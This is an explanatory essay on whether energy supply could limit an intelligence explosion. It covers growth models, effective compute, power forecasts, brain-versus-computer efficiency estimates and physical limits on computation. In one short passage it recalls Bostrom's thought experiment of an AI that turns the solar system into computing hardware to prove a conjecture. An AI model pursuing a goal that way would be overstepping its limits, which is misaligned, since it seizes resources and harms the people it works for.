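# Could energy supply limit or stop an intelligence explosion?

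## What is an intelligence explosion, and how could energy stop one?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved AI makes further improvements faster. The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Such a system is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans, or human groups, across nearly all intellectual work.

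Good left open how much each round of improvement would yield. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, later made this the central issue, asking how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose AI capability, A, grows at a rate of k·A^r, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite in the model at a finite date.

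Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats the explosive stretch as the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Growth is steep until some effect that was negligible at the start comes to dominate, and then the curve flattens. In the simplest version, the growth rate is kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The ceiling reduces the growth rate by an unnoticeable 1% when A is a hundredth of K, and by half when A is half of K. Whether energy could stop an intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on how high K is, and in particular on whether AI would surpass the best humans while still far below K or stall before surpassing them.

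### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, better training data and better ways of using computation while a model works on a problem. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which need power to run.

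The loops run at very different speeds. In the 2026 paper, Forethought estimates that redesigning the "scaffold", the ordinary software wrapped around a model, takes seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technique takes decades. The fastest loop also needs the least new equipment. If it were enough on its own, it would cause a software-only explosion, driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips and power. Chip production is at the opposite extreme. At full speed, it would be part of an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

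### Energy, power and operations per joule

Energy is an amount, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. Power is the rate of using it, and one watt is one joule per second. A 10-watt light bulb uses 3,000 joules in five minutes. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours. That is 2,160 joules, enough to run the same bulb for a little under four minutes. For whole industries and countries, a more convenient unit is the gigawatt (GW), which is a billion watts. New Zealand's power demand peaks at about 7 GW and New York State's at about 31 GW.

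AI computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Computing efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, written FLOP/J. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per second for each watt, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Since a watt is a joule per second, that is 1.4 trillion FLOP/J.

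Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 operations for training a recent leading model. On H100s running at their rated peak, this would take 7 × 10^13 joules, or about 20 gigawatt-hours. A developer could use that energy by drawing 8 megawatts for 100 days or 83 megawatts for ten. Real runs need several times more energy, because chips fall short of their rating and the building around them also draws power. A cap on power therefore slows a given computation but does not by itself make it impossible. Writers who warn of an energy "limit" do not always make clear whether they mean an impossibility or a delay. Because an intelligence explosion is by definition fast, a long enough delay might be enough to prevent one.

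### Effective compute as a product

The three loops correspond to three factors in a product:

effective compute = algorithmic gain × FLOP/J × power

Multiplying power, in joules per second, by operations per joule gives operations per second. Algorithmic gain multiplies that result. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the gain is 3, and the same machines can do work that used to require three times as many. Forethought uses the same three factors, measuring chip technology in FLOP/J and chip production by the energy the chips use.

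When quantities multiply, their growth rates add if growth is measured in doublings per year. Ostrovsky reports that the power data centres need for AI has been doubling every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, finds that leading chips become 40% more efficient each year, or about half a doubling. Gains from better algorithms are much harder to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of about 3× to 4× a year, but argues that they agree by accident, since some concern training models and another concerns running them. Taking 3× as an example gives about 1.6 doublings a year.

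Together, the three factors give 3.1 doublings a year, so effective compute grows 8.4-fold annually. If power stopped growing entirely, the other two factors would still increase effective compute 4.2-fold a year. Growth would slow considerably but would be far from stopping, with the doubling time lengthening from just under four months to just under six.

The arithmetic overstates the case against an energy limit in one respect, because the three factors depend on one another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips and power. A site with a fixed power supply can get more operations per joule only by replacing its old chips with new ones, which factories must keep producing. A freeze on power could therefore slow progress on the other two factors, even though it doesn't limit them directly. How much it would slow them is an empirical question,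 and much of the disagreement about energy and intelligence explosions is over the answer.

Some recent evidence suggests that the factors can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 most likely came from better software, though newer chips with faster memory may account for part of it.

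The balance between the factors also changes over time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future of technology, wrote *Energy requirements of the singularity* when the world produced about 22,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a third less than now. Computing capacity was then growing by 58% a year and operations per joule by about 56% (doubling every 1.57 years), so the total energy that computing used hardly changed. AI chips are still becoming more efficient quickly, but developers are now adding computation much faster, so AI's power use is growing.

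### The energy argument, premise by premise

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to neuroscience, put the objection compactly. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hawkins as holding that "exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources", energy among them, and that there are always limits to this. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

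1. More intelligence needs more computation.
2. Computation needs energy, and gains in efficiency cannot save energy fast enough to offset the growing need.
3. The supply of energy is fixed, or grows slowly.
4. So the process stops early, before AI gets far beyond human ability.

Premise 1 is plausible if "computation" means effective compute. It is much less plausible if it means physical operations, because a better algorithm can deliver more capability from the same number of them. But on the first reading, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which must then account for efficiency gains in software as well as in chips. Hawkins's sentence doesn't do this. Effective compute can grow exponentially on constant power for a limited period, as the 4.2-fold example shows. Hawkins is right that this can't continue indefinitely, because neither algorithms nor chips can improve forever.

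Whether premise 3 holds depends on the energy source. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) found that world electricity demand has grown by about 2.7% a year over the past decade. At that pace, it doubles in 26 years. In 2025, nuclear output rose by 1.3% and hydropower by 0.1%, while solar rose by 30%.

The word "early" in the conclusion also implicitly assumes that the limit would take hold before AI had far surpassed humans. People worry about intelligence explosions because of what a superintelligence might do. A limit that took hold later would determine where AI capabilities levelled off, but would leave most of that worry in place.

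People who argue that energy could limit or stop an intelligence explosion are making three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One way energy could stop an intelligence explosion is if a machine of the relevant ability needed more power than anybody could supply. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued along these lines from an estimate of the power a computer equivalent to a brain would use. Sandberg replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, partly on the ground that Krauss assumed the energy used per operation halved every three years, when it had been halving about every year and a half. The power required for a given ability is effective compute ÷ (algorithmic gain × FLOP/J), so an estimate based on today's machines becomes too high as software or chips improve.

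Another claim is that AI's demand for energy would grow faster than people can build power stations, even if no single machine needs too much. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that even a million-fold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, including hardware production and energy. Progress would then depend on expanding the whole economy, which humans and machines are already doing. Kent Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, adds an ecological version: technology depends on a healthy biosphere, and climate change and resource exhaustion could undermine it in the near future. Testing whether demand would outgrow supply requires comparing their growth rates, and the size of any particular machine hardly matters. If supply did fall behind, the consequence would be milder than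 failing to meet an energy requirement. Growth in AI's power use would slow to match growth in supply, while software and chips kept improving at whatever pace they could.

The last of the three claims is that physics sets a final ceiling. Erasing a bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit), and the Sun's power output is finite. This is the safest of the three claims but, on its own, the least useful to a sceptic, who also has to show that the ceiling is low. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies to Hawkins that physical limits exist but are high enough to allow an intelligence that could transform the solar system. Forethought, in a research note it describes as rough, estimates that the energy going to AI chips could grow about 100,000-fold on Earth-based solar power alone. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the energy could still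 grow about 1,000-fold.

### Seven doublings

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once, which is more than they actually use. To get this figure, Epoch multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, and then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building.

Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) puts world electricity output in 2025 at 31,779 terawatt-hours, a figure from the think-tank Ember. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of 3.6 terawatts (TW), or 3,600 GW. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives a lower figure of 28,600 terawatt-hours, or an average of 3.3 TW. Starting from 30 GW, AI would reach the world's present average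 electricity output after about seven doublings (60, 120, 240, 480, 960, 1,920 and 3,840 GW). The exact number is 6.9 using the larger figure and 6.8 using the smaller.

Seven doublings take seven years at one doubling a year, which is roughly the recent pace, and end in late 2032. At one doubling a month, they take seven months. Faster growth brings the end date forward but doesn't change the number of doublings.

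Changing the assumptions shifts the number of doublings less than one might expect. If the chips draw half their rated power on average, that adds one doubling. If AI could take all the energy that people use, including the fuel in cars and furnaces, the total would be 655 exajoules a year, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), or about 21 TW, and the number of doublings would rise to 9.4. But homes and hospitals need electricity too. Forethought supposes that AI's share might reach 10 to 30% of the world's electricity, which leaves between three and a half and just over five doublings from present supply. Ordinary growth of 2.7% a year would increase that supply by a fifth in seven years, adding only about a quarter of one doubling.

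Exponential growth in power use therefore exhausts existing supply quickly, and an explosion that relied on power alone would be short. Seven doublings of power multiply computation by 128. Software and chips also improve in the meantime, so the speed of the build-out does matter. At the illustrative rates above, they would multiply effective compute by a further 23,000 or so over seven years, but by only 2.3 over seven months. A very fast build-out of power would thus reach the electricity limit with much less capability, unless software and chip design had also sped up, as they are expected to in an intelligence explosion.

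### Which singularity?

How much energy an intelligence explosion would need depends on what one expects to happen. Futurists often speak of a "technological singularity", a term that covers the intelligence explosion and several other ideas. Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and considers the energy demand of each. Three of them share a row in the table because Sandberg treats them together.

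| Meaning of "singularity" | Energy it would need |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Might rise, or fall if efficiency improves faster than activity grows |
| Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion; emergence of superintelligence | Unclear |
| Prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee events | Nothing in particular |
| Phase transition, a sudden reorganisation of society | Perhaps one fixed and possibly large amount, perhaps none |
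| Complexity disaster, a series of ever-faster crises | Rapidly rising, which is what causes the crises |
| Inflexion point, halfway along civilisation's growth | May coincide with peak energy use |
| Infinite progress | Not normally possible in a finite physical world |

A process that uses extreme power for its mass need not use much energy in total. Sandberg discusses the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure of complexity, which is the power that flows through each kilogram of a system. A very small machine could score very high on that measure while drawing little from the grid. Heat would then be the constraint. If a machine sheds waste heat by radiating it from its surface and has a maximum temperature, it must shrink in proportion as its power per kilogram rises to avoid overheating.

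Sandberg leaves open two possibilities for the intelligence explosion itself. Superintelligence might depend on a few clever insights and need only modest energy, or it might take a huge project in the style of deep learning, with masses of data and a great deal of power. Developers have so far taken the second route, with training runs of 10^26 operations and power demand that doubles yearly. Yet the energy needed for any given level of ability keeps falling, as Ostrovsky points out, and total use rises because developers put the savings into larger models. Current energy use therefore shows roughly how much it takes to reach a level of ability first, but it may greatly overstate how much the same ability will need a few years later.

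## Would a superintelligence need more power than civilisation produces?

Some scientists have calculated that a human-level or superhuman machine would need more energy than people could supply. They estimated either the power the machine would draw while running or the energy needed to create it. The energy to create it is needed only once, however many copies of the machine then run.

### Ten terawatts for one mind

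In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) wrote that a computer with the storage and processing ability of a human mind would need more than 10 TW, which was within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. A brain uses about 10 W, so computers were about 10^12 times less efficient. If operations per joule doubled every three years, as Krauss assumed, computers would need about forty doublings, or 120 years, to catch up. Krauss thought they were very unlikely to get that far without a fundamental change in how they compute.

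The essay doesn't derive the 10 TW figure. Sandberg tried to reconstruct it in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. At 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for computers then in use, 10 TW would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. That is higher than most estimates of how many operations per second a brain performs. The research group AI Impacts had collected several of these estimates, with a median of 10^18.

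H100s, at 1.4 trillion FLOP/J, could perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second on about 290 MW, and 10^18 on 0.7 MW. These figures assume the chips run at their rated peak and count each "operation" in a brain estimate as one FLOP, which is not necessarily right. But even if the 290 MW figure were a hundred times too low, the power needed would be 29 GW, still far below 10 TW.

A separate weakness of Krauss's timetable is that a machine doesn't have to be as energy-efficient as a brain to matter. Ostrovsky reports that Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1.7 GW data centre by early 2028. Cutting a machine's power needs from 10 TW to 1 GW would require a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, or just over 13 doublings. That would take 40 years at Krauss's pace and 21 years at the faster pace Sandberg cites.

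### Two hundred years of energy for evolution

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that artificial evolution might produce human-level AI and then improve on it. In artificial evolution, a program generates a population of candidates, tests each one in a simulated environment and breeds from the best. If testing one candidate takes energy e, testing a population of p candidates over g generations takes g × p × e.

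Winfield published the main calculation in *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014). Testing one candidate with a human's number of neurons and synapses might take 0.1 exajoules (EJ), or 10^17 joules. Winfield multiplied this by a million to allow for populations, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs, and called that factor very optimistic. The total is 100,000 EJ, or nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ a year.

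Most of the figures needed for an estimate are in a conference paper, Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. The most complex robot controllers anyone had evolved by then had about 100 artificial neurons, somewhat fewer than a nematode worm has. Evolving one might take a population of 100, a thousand generations and ten hours on a good PC, using 9,000 kilojoules in all. Evolving a network the size of a human brain would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy.

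Multiplying 9,000 kilojoules by 10^10 does give about 0.1 EJ, but Winfield doesn't show this step, so the match may be a coincidence. The 9,000 kilojoules also covers the entire run of 100,000 tests, and a single test uses only 90 joules. Starting from 90 joules, the same scaling and the same factor of a million give 0.9 to 90 EJ, or between 15 hours and two months of the world's energy use in 2010. There is good reason to start higher, because 90 joules runs the PC for about a third of a second and Winfield expected complex creatures to need longer tests. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

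Natural evolution doesn't narrow the range much. Winfield estimated that it used at least 8,000 EJ, counting only the food energy of our direct ancestors' populations, and at most 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, counting all the sunlight that living things have ever captured.

In any case, developers train neural networks by calculating how each connection contributed to an error and adjusting all of them at once, whereas evolution depends only on which candidates did better. Training the final version of Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. A training run of 10^26 operations takes a few times 10^14 joules in practice, so 100,000 EJ would power hundreds of millions of such runs. Companies spend many times more computation on experiments than on final runs, but including experiments reduces that number by a factor of only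 10 to 100.

### The Erasi equation

The most explicit calculation is by Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They call it the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E is the power the superintelligence would draw, and E_brain is the power of one human brain, estimated at 12 W. f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking. The superintelligence has to exceed the combined intelligence of G people by a margin s.

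Nearly all the work goes into f. Stiefel and Coggan take it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts.
2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, which makes 2.7 megawatts.
3. A human brain has a thousand times as many again, which makes 2.7 GW.
4. The simulation was slow. One second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute, about 30,000 times longer than in the animal.

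They conclude from step 3 that a brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient than a computer. They multiply this by 30,000 to correct for speed and get f = 2.7 × 10^13.

The paper's figure is four times too high, because dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10^8. Comparing energy instead of power confirms this. Simulating one second takes 2.7 GW for eight hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules, which the paper also states. A brain uses 12 joules in a second, so the energy ratio is 6.5 × 10^12, which is 2.25 × 10^8 multiplied by the 28,800 seconds in eight hours.

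For G they use the whole human population, 8 billion, because humanity's achievements are collective. For s they use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and they expect the gap between a superintelligence and us to be roughly the gap between us and great apes. With their own f, the result is 7.8 × 10^24 W, or about 2% of the Sun's output. If the machine has to outperform only one person (G = 1), it needs about 10^15 W. Correcting the slip lowers these figures to 1.9 × 10^24 W and 2.3 × 10^14 W (230 TW). Even the smaller figure is eleven times humanity's total energy use, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

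Stiefel and Coggan said in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the energy use of present-day chips "will prevent" superintelligence. In the published paper, they call the barrier "significant if not insurmountable". They don't claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that computers built more like living tissue might get past the barrier.

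### The value of f depends on the simulation

Stiefel and Coggan regard their f as a lower limit, because Blue Brain left out much of what happens in a brain, including learning and most of the chemistry inside cells. Other simulations give very different values.

In 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had almost ten million neurons, each modelled with its branches, and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025). If Fugaku drew about 30 megawatts, scaling up by neuron count, as Stiefel and Coggan do, gives an f of about 8 × 10^11.

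Simulating simpler neurons lowers f much further. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,012 graphics chips. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The paper doesn't give a power figure, but at an assumed 400 W per chip, f is between 30 and 55 million. The model is much simpler than a brain in other ways too. For example, it has at most about 1,000 synapses per neuron, while a real neuron may have 10,000.

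Another approach compares the energy used each time a signal arrives at a synapse. The brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), according to an estimate cited in *neuroAIx-Framework*. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reports 5.8 microjoules on an ordinary computing cluster and 5.9 on SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating neurons. On a less demanding network, SpiNNaker had used only 0.02 microjoules. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found the brain to be only about 10,000 times more efficient than a chip that imitates neurons with analogue circuits.

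| What is compared with a brain | f |
| --- | --- |
| Blue Brain, as Stiefel and Coggan give it | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| Blue Brain, with the slip corrected | 6.5 × 10^12 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, scaled up | about 8 × 10^11 |
| Computing cluster, per synaptic signal | 8 × 10^6 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Lu and colleagues' whole human brain | 3 × 10^7 to 5.5 × 10^7 |
| Analogue brain-like chip | about 10^4 |

The values differ by a factor of more than a billion, mostly because the researchers simulated different amounts of biological detail. None of the simulations can think like a person, so none shows how much of that detail thinking requires. Lu and colleagues came closest to testing a mental task. They fed their model signals derived from a brain scan of someone looking at pictures, and the model's activity predicted how pleasant that person found each picture, with a correlation of 0.575.

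### Must equal intelligence mean equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan answer that the choice of model hardly matters, because a machine can equal a brain only by doing an equal amount of computation. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether a car or an ox pulls it. They exclude "shortcuts", such as 20,000 lines of very clever code, because they think clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be truly intelligent.

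They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's anatomy, and that leaving out biological detail might cut the power requirement by a factor of 1,000. They think this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. But for G = 1 and the corrected f, it brings the requirement down to about 230 GW, a fifth of the American generating capacity they use for comparison. With that saving, G determines whether the machine would need orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country has, which they claim follows from any reasonable assumptions.

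The cart analogy is also doubtful. Friction and distance determine the work needed to move a cart, but nothing comparable determines the computation needed for a mental task. Sandberg had made this point against Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, using the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A person needs about an hour, during which a 12 W brain uses 43,000 joules. A computer needs microseconds, and a 100 W processor that took 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule, about four million times less. Brains are efficient at running neurons, but a person has to sort a list in slow, deliberate steps that each involve huge numbers of neurons.

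Sandberg's other examples are of savings within neural computation. Simulating a millisecond of a neuron's activity takes about 1,200 FLOP with a standard detailed model, but only 13 with a simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that behaves similarly. Special-purpose chips can save another factor of ten to a hundred. Artificial networks can also directly carry out some useful operations that brains can at best approximate, such as inverting a large matrix.

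Physics gives another reason to doubt that a simulation's arithmetic measures the brain's own computation. The scaled-up Blue Brain simulation would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP per second to run in real time. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows a 12 W brain to erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits per second. (Sandberg's figure is 1.6 × 10^22, partly because it assumes 20 W.) So the simulation would do about a hundred times more operations than the brain could do if each one erased a single bit. The simulation has to solve equations to find out how ions will move, which a brain doesn't need to do. Similarly, simulating the electrons in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, but a second pocket calculator could do the same sums on a few milliwatts.

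All this undermines brain simulation as a guide to the minimum energy needed for general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the minimum is low. Sandberg concedes that other systems might need far less energy than a brain for the same mental tasks, or far more. The examples available in 2016 were narrow, such as recognising speech or objects. In 2023, Stiefel and Coggan could still reasonably reply that success in limited domains proves little.

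### What AI does on tens of gigawatts

By mid-2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide. On the corrected Blue Brain figures, simulating a single mouse brain in real time takes 78 GW. If AI needed as much power for the same ability, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which together need 30 GW at full power, would match less than half a mouse brain.

Those chips and their successors now do much more than that. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the proof as the latest of hundreds of solutions to long-standing problems found with AI since September. Techno-Science's *An AI solves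 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that Alpöge has acknowledged Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Even if 30 GW of chips had done nothing else for those six weeks, they would have used 0.11 EJ, about what Winfield allowed for testing a single evolved candidate.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same conjecture in a 2014 thought experiment, in which an AI is asked to prove the conjecture and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The article also warns that AI's mathematical ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so it might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Stiefel and Coggan similarly considered building a footpath, which requires spatial planning and many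 tools and materials, to be beyond any AI of 2023.

The gap is too large to be explained by mathematics being only part of human intelligence. Even if a mathematician at work uses just a hundredth of the brain's capacity, matching one would still take 780 GW under the corrected equation. An intelligence explosion also needs AI that can do AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, so the AI needn't match people at physical tasks such as laying a footpath.

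A better way to estimate f is to compare the energy that people and machines use on the same kind of work. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his use of Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). The agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours on an average day, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 5.9. A 12 W brain uses 0.096 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour working day. If the agents did about one person's work, f would be around 30, with a range of 12 to 61.

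That condition matters because Hausfather measured electricity, not how much human work was replaced. Usage also differs greatly between people. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made a similar estimate from his own logs. According to The Climate Brink, his median session used 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's, which often involved several agents analysing large datasets.

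For short written answers, f may even be below 1. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that the median query to a leading model uses 0.31 watt-hours. A brain running at 12 W uses that much in about a minute and a half, and many of the answers would take a person longer to write. This comparison leaves out both the energy used to train the model and the energy a person's brain uses over twenty years of growing up.

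Some of these comparisons favour humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee's whole body did over a two-hour game, according to Winfield's *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*. Compared with a 12 W brain alone, f is about 400,000. Winfield conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. This may be right, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo, which beat Lee without simulating him.

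### The equation with other values

The Erasi equation's inputs are out of date, but it is still a convenient way to see which assumptions matter. An f of 1,000 is cautious compared with coding agents, since it leaves a margin of about thirty times for work that AI does less efficiently. With s = 3, as throughout the table, matching one person takes 12 × 1,000 × 3 = 36,000 W, or 36 kilowatts.

| f | One person | One million people | Eight billion people |
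| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 × 10^12 (Blue Brain, corrected) | 230 TW | 2.3 × 10^20 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| 1,000 | 36 kW | 36 GW | 288 TW |
| 30 (coding agents) | 1.1 kW | 1.1 GW | 8.6 TW |
| 1 (as efficient as a brain) | 36 W | 36 MW | 288 GW |

At f = 1,000, outdoing a million people takes about as much power as AI already uses. Outdoing all of humanity takes 288 TW, about fourteen times the world's total energy use. So a sceptic can still arrive at an impossible power requirement, but only by assuming a very large G. At f = 30, outdoing all eight billion people takes 8.6 TW, more than twice the world's electricity output but less than half its total energy use. How much lower f could go depends partly on how close brains already are to the physical limits of efficient computing.

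Stiefel and Coggan justify G = 8 billion by arguing that the sum of human efforts drives the species forward. They acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but still multiply by the whole population. Most of what eight billion brains do is duplicated, since each person separately sees, walks, talks and learns to read, whereas developers can train a model once and copy it. Very few people work on improving AI. If 100,000 did the work that mattered, outdoing them at f = 1,000 would take 3.6 GW.

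There is even less evidence for the value of s. It comes from the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees, but an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours. The right value could also be much higher than 3. At f = 1,000, 36 GW would give a single system three million times the computation needed to match one person. If that were enough to produce a mind far better than any human's, present power supplies would suffice. If ability rose so slowly with computation that s had to be a billion, the system would need 12 TW, slightly more than Krauss's original figure.

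## How much more computation can be got from each joule?

At its rated peak, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation. The physical minimum is millions of times lower, so in principle a fixed supply of power could support far more computing than it does now. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement is achievable in practice, because most of it may require kinds of computer that nobody yet knows how to build at scale.

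### The least heat a bit can cost

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the floor in 1961. A memory cell holding an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit means forcing the cell into one particular state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. For a system with W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

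E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A colder computer has a lower minimum, but on Earth its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the inputs can't be recovered from the output. A sum of 12, for example, could come from 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Forethought uses this to calculate a ceiling on FLOP/J. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding up to 10 erasures gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. For 16-bit numbers, the same reasoning gives about 20 erasures and a ceiling half as high, which is still 12 million times what an H100 achieves at that precision.

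### Why real chips spend so much more

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy use of current chips. CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips, and a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules.

| Step | Typical energy |
| --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.000003 fJ |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
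| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80,000 fJ, over 500 times as much as the operation that uses it. Chips can keep the energy per operation low only by using each number many times after fetching it.

Most of the energy used to move data goes into charging wires. Each time a wire changes voltage, the chip loses roughly C × V², where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. With 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, that is about 100 fJ for every millimetre a bit travels. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so wires have taken a growing share of the total energy.

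The arithmetic itself also uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Random heat would constantly flip a bit held with only kT ln 2 of energy, and making it reliable takes ten to a hundred times more. Ordinary chips lose this energy as heat each time a bit switches. A circuit that only multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and a practical chip needs a lot of other circuitry around its multipliers. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

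### Sixteen years at the present rate

Ho and colleagues estimated how far ordinary chips could improve by adding up the two main losses:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They gave each quantity a range. For example, the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and one 4-bit operation might need 30 to 3,000 switches. At the middle of every range, switches and wires each lose about 5 × 10^-17 joules. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J. They assumed that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the 16-bit ceiling at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's figure.

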